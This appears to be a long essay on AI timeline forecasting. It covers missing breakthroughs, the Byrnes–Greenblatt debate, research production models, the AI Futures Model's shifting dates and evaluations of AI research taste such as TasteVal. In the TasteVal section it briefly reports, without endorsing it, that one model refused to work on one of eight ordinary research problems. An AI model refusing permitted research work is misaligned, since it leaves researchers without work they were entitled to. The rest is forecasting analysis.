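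The last row gives a shorter wait for the next breakthrough because it counts smaller ones. That doesn't necessarily mean superhuman AI will arrive sooner, because we may need more breakthroughs of that size. If we need four more, the formula gives a median wait of 16 years, the same as for one breakthrough as large as deep learning.

Alexander's list also leaves out backpropagation, which falls in the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Adding it would make long waits between breakthroughs look less normal.

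### One missing idea or several

Alexander's argument assumes that one new paradigm will be enough. If k equally difficult ideas are missing, the chance that all of them arrive within t years is

(t / (T + t))^k.

With T = 9 and two missing ideas, the chance of having both reaches 25% after nine years, rather than after three. The median waits also increase quickly, although less than they would if the number of researchers weren't growing.

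| Missing ideas | Median wait, counting years | Median wait, 9% growth in researchers | Median wait, 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 5.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 22 years | 9.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 3 | 35 years | 13 years | 7.7 years |

These waits are the same whether the ideas must come one after another at a common rate or separate groups search for all of them at once with independent chances of success.

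Davidson tested a version of his model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and got an apparently opposite result. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two. He had kept the chance of success in the first century fixed, so adding requirements made AGI less likely in the early decades and more likely later. The model also assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, so researchers might already have completed the rest.

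A forecaster can therefore believe that AGI needs dozens of breakthroughs and still expect it soon, if most of them have already happened. A list of the abilities intelligence requires, such as memory, planning and learning from experience, supports a long timeline only if several of them are still missing and need separate new ideas. One new idea might supply several abilities at once, as the transformer improved translation, programming and much else.

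### The Median Group's list of insights

The Median Group, a small research group, tried to use the number of ideas already found to estimate how many are missing. In 2018 it published a list of the major technical insights behind AI, going back to Han dynasty China, along with who discovered each one. Users of its interactive model enter their guess of the share of necessary insights already found, and the model extrapolates the rate of discovery to calculate how long the rest will take.

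An insight here means an advance that lets AI do more with the same resources. The model leaves out growth in computing power, on the assumption that putting more resources into old methods will never be enough.

The result depends largely on the guess about what share of the needed insights researchers have already found. Suppose the list contains 200 insights and researchers are adding two a year. If the share is 95%, about ten insights are missing and the wait is about five years. At 80%, 50 are missing and the wait is 25 years. At 50%, 200 are missing and the wait is a century. People have no reliable way to tell whether the true share is 50% or 95%, and a low guess can push the estimated date centuries into the future.

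If researchers have found half the insights and the rate of discovery rises by 9% a year, finding the rest would take 26 years, rather than the century it would take at a constant rate. But early insights may have been easier to find, in which case the rest would take longer.

A list also gives every entry the same weight, even one like the transformer, which accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If insights differ this much in importance, researchers could find 95% of them and still miss most of the benefit, or find only half and get nearly all of it.

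The names of the discoverers may be more useful than the forecast. Someone can check how often the same people appear, where they worked and whether outsiders contributed more at the start of a new approach. If 200 insights came from 180 people, the next ten would probably come from people nobody is watching. It would be easier to guess who will make them if the 200 came from only 40 people. But such a list probably overstates the importance of famous people, because they tend to get more credit than lesser-known people for similar work (the Matthew effect).

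### A small team with a new paradigm

The methods above treat a new breakthrough as one more step towards superhuman AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that the next paradigm could lead almost all the way there. He expects a small group to develop it with few resources. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks it will take only about 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superhuman AI. A team of 15 could do even 30 person-years of work in two years.

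Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. Its structure is much the same throughout, and he believes it runs roughly one general learning algorithm. The plans for the brain and the rest of the body have to fit into about 25,000 genes. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that nobody has found it yet.

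Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump depends on how a brain-like system would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation stops helping near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go from scratch. For most of its development, language models would outperform it at everything, so it would attract little money or attention. By the time it overtook them, its developers would have solved nearly all the difficult problems. More training and a little more research would then take it past the best humans.

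Byrnes also expects training to be very cheap. He guesses it would need less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. At 2025 prices, roughly $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, that would cost about $13,000. Once people knew the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it.

Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its learning algorithm, which might suggest that another ten years won't be enough. One reply is that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments on the necessary scale, which is also why Davidson ignored failures before 2000. By one rough estimate, a brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and the cost of that much computing may fall to around $30,000 by 2030. Byrnes expects the new paradigm in 5 to 25 years, but stresses that nobody knows.

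### Greenblatt's replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the new paradigm would arrive almost complete. He thinks that long before anyone has the finished version, somebody will probably have a weaker one that needs far more compute to get the same results. Even a simple central idea can take a long time to turn into a working system. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how language models work, but people needed years of research to make them as good as they are now.

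He also expects researchers to combine early versions of the new learning method with existing models. Even if brains do not learn mainly by imitation, an artificial system could learn partly from human text and partly by the new method. This would make the system useful sooner and spread the improvement over a longer period.

Byrnes thinks that adding imitation would do more harm than good. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a system trained to imitate Bob would learn to repeat it. Making Alice repeat things automatically might stop her from learning properly. Greenblatt replies that language models learn general skills from the text they imitate, so developers should be able to find some good use for that text. The history of AI favours Greenblatt, since OpenAI trained its reasoning models by reward but started from models that had learned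 from human text.

Greenblatt's other main objection concerns compute. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligent system on a gaming graphics card. He estimates from the record of Go programs that moving from a skilled human's level to far above the best human takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. A lab that already had enough spare chips could make the move much faster.

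Byrnes's strongest reply is to ask what would slow the process down. For progress to be gradual, some ingredient has to be hard to improve while the system is already useful, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt answers that efficiency is one. An early system might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain to learn the same things, and researchers would need time to close that gap even if they understood the main idea.

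Another participant in the debate argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless, so a brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that help on their own. If so, AI researchers who find half of them should already have something useful. But engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might not get it to move until they added the last piece, even though its inventors had improved it gradually. The order in which researchers find the parts could therefore make progress sudden, although evolution was gradual.

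| | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions | Worse than language models until almost finished | Useful but inefficient, and combined with language models |
| Compute at first | Roughly one gaming graphics card | A large cluster of chips |
| From first impressive results to superhuman AI | 0 to 2 years | About six months to a few years, possibly a decade |
| Most likely to get there first | A small group that few people are watching | An organisation with a very large data centre |
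| Warning for everyone else | Perhaps none | A period in which AI visibly does much of the work of AI research |

Greenblatt's and Byrnes's estimates of speed overlap more than this disagreement suggests. They disagree more about how visible progress would be. In Greenblatt's scenario, governments and competitors would see AI take over more and more research work before it became superhuman. The crucial project in Byrnes's scenario might look like unfashionable academic research until its last months, and one training run could take the system from unimpressive to superhuman.

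Events since 2025 have made Byrnes's case look weaker. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. To show that a simple answer can stay hidden for many years, he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. The long wait fits Byrnes's point, but it ended with the help of a language model. If a new paradigm is necessary, language models may well help to find it, and the labs that can run the most of them would have an advantage. Byrnes's response is that it hardly matters who or what discovers the paradigm, because the dangerous period starts afterwards.

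Past breakthroughs support parts of both views. Small teams with modest equipment developed AlexNet and the transformer, so the first version of a new paradigm could easily come from outside the largest labs. But those teams did not go on to build the most powerful systems alone. Most of the transformer's benefit appeared only when companies trained much larger models, which is closer to Greenblatt's account. A probability of around 5% seems reasonable for Byrnes's full scenario, in which a small group reaches superhuman AI cheaply and almost without warning.

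Even 5% affects how much a forecaster can learn from the size and progress of the frontier labs. If the labs lost their hundred best researchers, it would do little to delay a team nobody had noticed, and a slowdown in spending on chips wouldn't stop an experiment that costs $13,000. The number of people working on alternatives to language models would matter more, but nobody has a good count of them.

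## Models of how researchers and computing power produce progress

Counting missing breakthroughs treats each one as an event that may or may not happen in a given year. Economists more often treat research as production, with researchers and equipment as inputs and a rate of progress as the output. Several AI forecasts now take this approach, so we can ask how their predicted dates would change with fewer researchers, better researchers or less compute.

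### The research production function

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a lab can get out of a given amount of compute, and let E be research effort. In the standard model,

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others. If λ is 0.75, twice the effort makes progress only 1.7 times as fast.

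The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If β were zero, a constant workforce could improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same effort produces falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues give the best-known evidence that β is above zero. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the industry had to add about 7% more researchers every year to keep the same pace. They found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

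Over long periods, progress depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call r. Each doubling of research effort eventually produces r doublings of the technology. For chips, r is about five, because chip density doubled about 21 times while the research workforce doubled about four times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for technology across the whole economy, which gives an r of 0.3. At that value, technology improves by 1.3% a year when research effort grows by 4.3% a year, as it did from 1930 to 2015.

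AI seems to lie between these cases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, though from limited data. METR assumes that in January 2026 AI software was becoming five times as efficient each year. If r is 1.5, research effort has to almost triple each year to sustain that pace, and progress would slow sharply if research effort stopped growing.

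### When researchers can replace compute

Research effort has several ingredients. In the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, it is

E = T × F(L, C),

where T is research taste, L is labour, C is experiment compute, and F is the rate at which the lab gets through experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds further inputs that could run short, including training data and the compute that AI systems use when they work as researchers.

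The form of F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

Suppose a lab hires ten times as many equally good researchers but gets no more chips. If labour and compute start out equally important, the lab's rate of experiments rises to

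(½ + ½ × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If substitution is easy, with a σ of 2 for example, ρ is 0.5 and the lab does 4.3 times as much work. If substitution is hard, with a σ of 0.5 for example, ρ is −1 and the lab does only 1.8 times as much.

| Substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| In between (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
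| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Impossible (σ = 0) | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The lab's progress speeds up by less than this because of λ. When λ is 0.75, multiplying the number of researchers by ten makes progress three times as fast if substitution is easy and 1.6 times as fast if it is hard.

Lab researchers interviewed by Forethought described several ways that labour can save compute. People with more time can remove subtle bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and test ideas on smaller models. They can also work on improvements that need no large experiments, such as the software that lets a model use tools. But new training methods eventually need testing at scale, and extra staff can't make the chips run those tests faster.

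In this model, research taste multiplies everything else, so a team with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same chips. In the hard-substitution case, hiring more people can never quite double a lab's effort, but doubling the team's taste would. So if compute is the bottleneck, the quality of researchers matters much more than their number.

### Estimates from four labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If labs switch heavily to compute when it gets cheaper, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

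Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that labs can very easily substitute compute for researchers. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it.

Their second estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour and compute can't replace each other at all. The two estimates differ because Whitfill and Wu here define the second input as the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models, rather than as raw compute. Models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each computing operation got cheaper. Labs therefore spent a growing share of their money on these experiments as they became more expensive, which firms usually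 do only when they have no good replacement.

The data can't settle which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of the labs' models should not have changed the answer. The large-experiments version assumes, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant by construction. Both versions use only 27 observations, count salespeople as well as researchers, and treat all workers as equally good.

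Once AI can do the research, an intelligence explosion on existing chips is possible if σ and r are both above one. Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest that r is. If σ is below one, Whitfill and Wu find that such an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible.

Part of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small models. Even if small models are a poor guide to large ones, a lab that can run few large experiments could instead perfect a model that needs a thousandth of the planned compute. It could then run far more experiments near that size. The lab would give up roughly four years of gains from better algorithms, which might be acceptable if research had become ten times as fast. The most reasonable guess for σ seems to be a little below one, and the AI Futures Model uses about 0.87. At that value,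 if labour and compute are equally important, ten times as many researchers would raise the rate of experiments about 2.9 times.

### Slower and faster companies

Another way to estimate the value of more and better researchers is to imagine having fewer and worse ones. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe three companies with the same total compute.

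| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All like the median at today's frontier labs | Like today's frontier labs after rapid hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

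NormalCorp is a future frontier lab. AutomatedCorp represents the same lab after it has automated its research, with AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. It gets 50 years because its researchers would do that much thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp gets a week, which is about how much thinking people would do in that year if they thought 50 times as slowly.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. SlowCorp's staff would have 625,000 chips each but hardly any time to decide how to use them. If replacing slow, mediocre staff with normal staff makes progress at least ten times as fast, replacing normal staff with huge numbers of fast, brilliant ones should speed it up at least as much. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects automation to speed up progress only a little has to explain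 why a similar change in the other direction would slow it down so much.

One can easily build a model in which the two steps have very different effects. SlowCorp has about 250 times less researcher time than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With a σ of 0.5 and the formula used earlier, SlowCorp would be 125 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly help.

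Such a model puts today's labs exactly at the point where more labour stops being useful. Greenblatt and Lifland think that would be a strange coincidence, because the compute researchers use has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet. They also imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times slower. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that faster minds would not help them.

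But labs choose how much to spend on people and on chips, which may explain why they are now near the point where both matter about equally. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that labs can't hire much faster or much better employees at any price, so their present mix of people and chips isn't a free choice.

A more serious objection is that labs have adapted to the staff and compute they have. A group of 800 people suddenly given 500 million chips for a week would waste most of the chips. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have built tools to plan and compare experiments automatically, and ways to finish a training run in a day. It would probably have relied earlier on letting models think for longer, which takes a lot of compute but little of the researchers' time. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than the thought experiment suggests. AutomatedCorp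 wouldn't benefit as much from this correction, so the inferred speed-up should be smaller.

The changes in staff quality are also asymmetric. SlowCorp loses all its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp replaces ordinary researchers with more of the best. If a lab needs only a few people with excellent taste to choose its research directions, losing them does great harm but having 200,000 adds little. The AI researchers might also think too much alike, a problem Greenblatt and Lifland assume developers will have solved.

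These objections make a fivefold to tenfold speed-up more plausible than a twentyfold one. The lower speed-up would still be in the range that the lab researchers gave Forethought, and even at fivefold, five years of software progress would happen in one.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines most of these ideas in one forecast. Many of its 33 parameters are informed guesses. Its simulations pass through three stages.

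In the first stage, AI takes over programming. The stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The original version estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's help with AI research.

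In the second stage, AI catches up with humans in research taste. Programming no longer limits the lab, but compute is still limited, so the lab has to choose which experiments to run. The stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, defined in the model as exceeding the best humans at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

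The model represents the gap between human researchers with a parameter, here called M, which is the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile divided by that of the median researcher. Its original value, 3.7, came largely from the twelve-person survey. The model measures an AI's taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher and assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, even beyond the human range. The 99.9th percentile is about three standard deviations above the median, so an AI z standard deviations above the median has roughly M^(z/3) times the median researcher's taste.

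| Taste of the best researchers (M) | AI at the level of the best humans | AI 6 standard deviations above the median | AI 9 standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the median | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.7 times | 3.7 | 14 | 51 |
| 4.35 times | 4.35 | 19 | 82 |

Nobody knows whether the pattern continues this far. If it does, as the model assumes, differences between human researchers matter even after humans have stopped doing the research. If the best people are far better than average, AI has much to gain in the model from going further in the same direction.

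Changing M has little direct effect on when the Automated Coder arrives, because that depends mostly on programming ability, but it has a large effect on how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. In the December 2025 version, with settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, this second period lasted five years in the median simulation. Setting M low could by itself lengthen it to more than six and a half years.

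A high M could instead start a runaway process. With Lifland's median settings, including an M of 3.7, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The growth in an AI's taste is proportional to the logarithm of M, so raising M to about 5.2 would stop the doublings from slowing down, and raising it further would make each doubling faster than the last. The estimate of M is based on twelve people's guesses and is close to this threshold.

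The parameter for how quickly AI acquires taste as it becomes more capable has an even larger effect. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set it at 3.0, while Lifland set it at 2.1. Lifland notes in an AI Futures Project explanation that using the lower value in Kokotajlo's model lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

### How the forecast has moved

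In April 2025, the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates research in 2027. With median settings, the scenario's model predicted superhuman programming in January 2027. The AI Futures Model predicted December 2031, nearly five years later.

About two years of that difference came from expecting AI to help less before it could do all the programming. The earlier model had not properly allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Adding experiment compute as an input accounted for another year, slower growth in compute and staff for another year, and changes to other parameters for the rest.

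AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because METR had measured faster growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete, and Kokotajlo had become more impressed by what AI agents could do. None of the listed reasons involved the number or quality of human researchers.

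In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and added two other ways of estimating them, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programming about twice as fast. The gain over normal speed was therefore 1, and it was doubling every five months. The Automated Coder would need a 20-fold speed-up, which is a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

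The three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and two of the methods rely on the same picture of how AI speeds up research. The August update also raised M to between 4 and 4.35, after the forecasters saw early results from a new test of research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste as well. In the simplified calculation, his two changes together would reduce the slowdown between doublings from 20% to about 6%. The project partly offset this by adding the time labs need to retrain models with new methods.

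Mowshowitz reported that by November 2026 the forecasters expected AI able to take over AI research in 2027. If superintelligence followed a year later, as it did in the model with Kokotajlo's spring settings, it would arrive in 2028. These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The model's central estimate has also moved by years in both directions since early 2025, so a forecaster should put a range of several years around the dates. Lifland's range in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

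### A slowdown around 2030

Lifland's range has such a long tail partly because the AI Futures Project expects growth in the model's inputs, compute and human labour, to slow over time. So if the Automated Coder has not arrived by 2030, people should not expect it a fixed number of years later.

Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, argues from the same slowdown that the yearly chance of success falls after about 2030 unless AI has taken over much of the research by then.

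Labs almost certainly can't keep increasing their compute at today's pace for much longer. Anthropic's compute spending has grown more than fourfold a year since 2023, and three more years at that pace would bring it to about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the American economy. Greenblatt and Lifland also expect compute growth to slow by about 2030, because of the extreme investment required and the limited capacity of chip factories. Chipmakers can shift capacity from other chips to AI chips, but once AI chips use most of it, further growth has to wait for new factories.

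METR's inputs show how large the effect might be. Its simple model assumes that research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with growth then slowing gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. With values from the middle of METR's ranges, and ignoring research done by AI, the total research input grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year before the slowdown, 1.6 just after it and 1.2 by 2058.

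If the yearly chance of reaching superhuman AI is proportional to the logarithm of that growth, a 10% chance in 2028 would fall to about 6% in 2030 and 2% in 2058. Most of that decline takes decades, so Todd's argument suggests that success is somewhat more likely in the next few years than in any later period of the same length, not that there is a sharp deadline.

Todd's argument also requires the difficulty of finding ideas to rise quickly enough. If every researcher-year had the same chance of producing the missing idea, the yearly chance would depend on the number of researchers, not on how fast that number grew, and would be highest after 2030, when the field would be at its largest. Bloom and colleagues' evidence supports Todd on this point, at least for steady improvements. It is much weaker evidence about rare breakthroughs, since chip density is the sum of thousands of small advances.

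Since Todd wrote in early 2025, frontier labs have kept increasing their staff and compute very quickly, which is consistent with the argument, although the wider field was already growing much more slowly. Progress in programming was faster than the AI Futures Project had expected. The predicted slowdown hasn't begun, so nobody can yet check whether the chance of success falls with it.

The exception in Todd's argument is becoming more important. If METR is right that AI is already greatly speeding up Anthropic's progress, research effort has begun to grow faster than the number of staff. A slowdown in hiring would then matter less, although a shortage of chips would limit both human and AI researchers.

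### How much the researchers change the date

In METR's model, the amount of research done depends on

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks limit the pace. If AI automates half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people.

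In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ (zeta) is about 0.7. Permanently losing half the researchers would therefore cut research by about 14% at first. But slower progress would also leave more of the easier ideas unused, so software efficiency would settle at about 80% of what it would otherwise have been instead of falling further behind. Because software and compute are both improving quickly, the field would reach each level of capability only one or two months late, or perhaps three if the difficulty of finding ideas is rising slowly.

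This delay is far shorter than the 20 months that the 2022 survey's answers implied for a five-year wait. That calculation treated the remaining research as a fixed amount of work and left out the growth in compute. METR's version is probably more accurate for the next few years, but it may understate the delay. Its value for α is an educated guess, and a sudden loss of half the world's researchers might also frighten investors and slow chip purchases. A delay of several months seems more reasonable.

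The share of work that only people can do also changes over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that makes AI researchers cheaper to run from progress that shrinks the set of tasks only humans can do. If research tasks are complements, as the paper assumes, cheaper AI labour soon stops helping while important tasks still need people, and humans remain a bottleneck until AI becomes more capable, even if a lab can run millions of copies. In METR's model, AI never automates every task, so halving the human staff slows research by the same 14% even when AI does 99% of the tasks. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually automates every task, and the number of human researchers then stops mattering.

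Researcher quality has less effect than one might expect on the period before automation. METR does not include research taste as a separate factor, and the AI Futures Model uses the average taste of a lab's researchers. With an M of 3.7, that average is only about 9% above the median, because exceptional people are rare. Compared with a normal lab, one staffed entirely by median researchers would be about 9% less productive, and one staffed entirely by researchers at the 99.9th percentile would be more than three times as productive.

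The averaging probably understates the importance of the best people, who often set the direction for others. If one person's taste determined a whole lab's direction, replacing that person with a median researcher could cut the lab's progress by almost three-quarters in this model. The actual reduction must be between 9% and that extreme, but the model does not determine where.

| Model | Half as many human researchers | A larger gap between the best and the median |
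|---|---|---|
| Compute-only model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | No effect | No effect |
| METR's simple model | One to three months later | Not included |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder somewhat later | Little effect on the Automated Coder, but a shorter time from there to superintelligence |
| Greenblatt and Lifland's companies | A large slowdown if the staff are also slower and weaker | Larger gains from automation, if AI matches the best |

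All four models assume that effort turns into progress fairly smoothly. If superhuman AI depends on one idea that few people are likely to have, losing those people could delay it by years, and none of the models would account for that delay. Their dates are therefore most useful to someone who thinks gradual improvements to present methods will be enough.

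## Tests of whether AI systems can do the research themselves

The AI Futures Model depends heavily on how quickly AI systems acquire research taste, which its forecasters have mostly had to guess. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to measure this directly. Their results are also evidence about whether people or AI systems will make the next breakthroughs.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI systems on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The system being tested decides which experiments to do and what to conclude from them. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or after five days, whichever comes first.

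For comparison, 24 human experts did the same job with the same programming assistant and budget, at least two per problem. They had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the topic first. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem and asked how much computing an AI system needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the AI system needed 10, the system's multiplier is 2.

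Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. (It refused to work on one of the eight problems.) Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that.

The quality of the final solutions improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are possible because progress slows towards the end of a run. If an expert makes 90% of the progress in the first 20 hours and the last 10% in the next 20, a slightly better researcher can save half the computing time.

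On the original AI Futures Model's scale of research taste, Opus 5.5 would be almost two standard deviations above the best of three experts, close to the scale's level for the best human researchers.

That comparison overstates Opus 5.5's research ability, because TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Its problems also have quick and reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the multipliers of two older Claude models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The models also did too little to rule out luck. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment, whereas in the strongest human attempts the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any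 improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas. An AI system compared 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs with the published literature, and found no invented component in any of them. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined published methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% substantially changed a published method. Five days on a fixed problem is very little time to invent something, so TasteVal can't show whether people are more inventive than AI systems.

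With Kokotajlo's August settings, the AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence is mid-2030. That date would move to late 2028 if the recent trend continued and applied to every part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. The fast trend covers less than a year of models, and nobody knows whether the ability to choose good problems is improving at the same rate. Making the date about six months earlier seems more reasonable than making it 19 months earlier.

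### Judging research ideas

It is harder to test whether an AI system can choose what to work on, because it may take years to find out whether a direction was good. TastyBench, a test from December 2025, avoided the wait by using old papers. AI models read short descriptions of 38 papers about training language models with rewards, and guessed which ones had gained citations fastest. Three leading models of the time all did badly. Citations are a doubtful measure of how good an idea is, since papers from famous labs attract them regardless. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that tests of this kind use finished work, whereas researchers have to choose a direction before they know the outcome.

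In August 2026 Anthropic published *TASTE*, a paper by Baig, Joren and Benton that tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even Fable 5's score may be due to luck.

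The experts' 77% is also less impressive in light of their initial disagreement. Before the discussions, and with the less confident judgements included, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time about proposals written for the same question. If a few people do have exceptional research taste, either none of them were among the ten or a good idea is hard to recognise from a written proposal. The test also rewards agreement with people, so a model with better taste than the researchers could score low.

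Models seem to do better at smaller choices. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next steps that AI models suggested in real research sessions with the ones the researchers had proposed. Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion was better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Researchers usually find out within hours or days whether a step was good, so AI developers can collect far more examples of such choices than of successful research programmes.

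### Research with and without a clear score

AI systems do best when they can measure their success with a number. Anthropic gave nine agents a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, without limiting it to the weaker model's level. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000. They worked 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for the two researchers, assuming eight-hour days.

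Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, let an agent use 11,000 H100 hours to find a better mix of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the model's average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's staff had used more than 200,000 chip hours to develop and test the earlier mix, but the agent could start from what they had learned.

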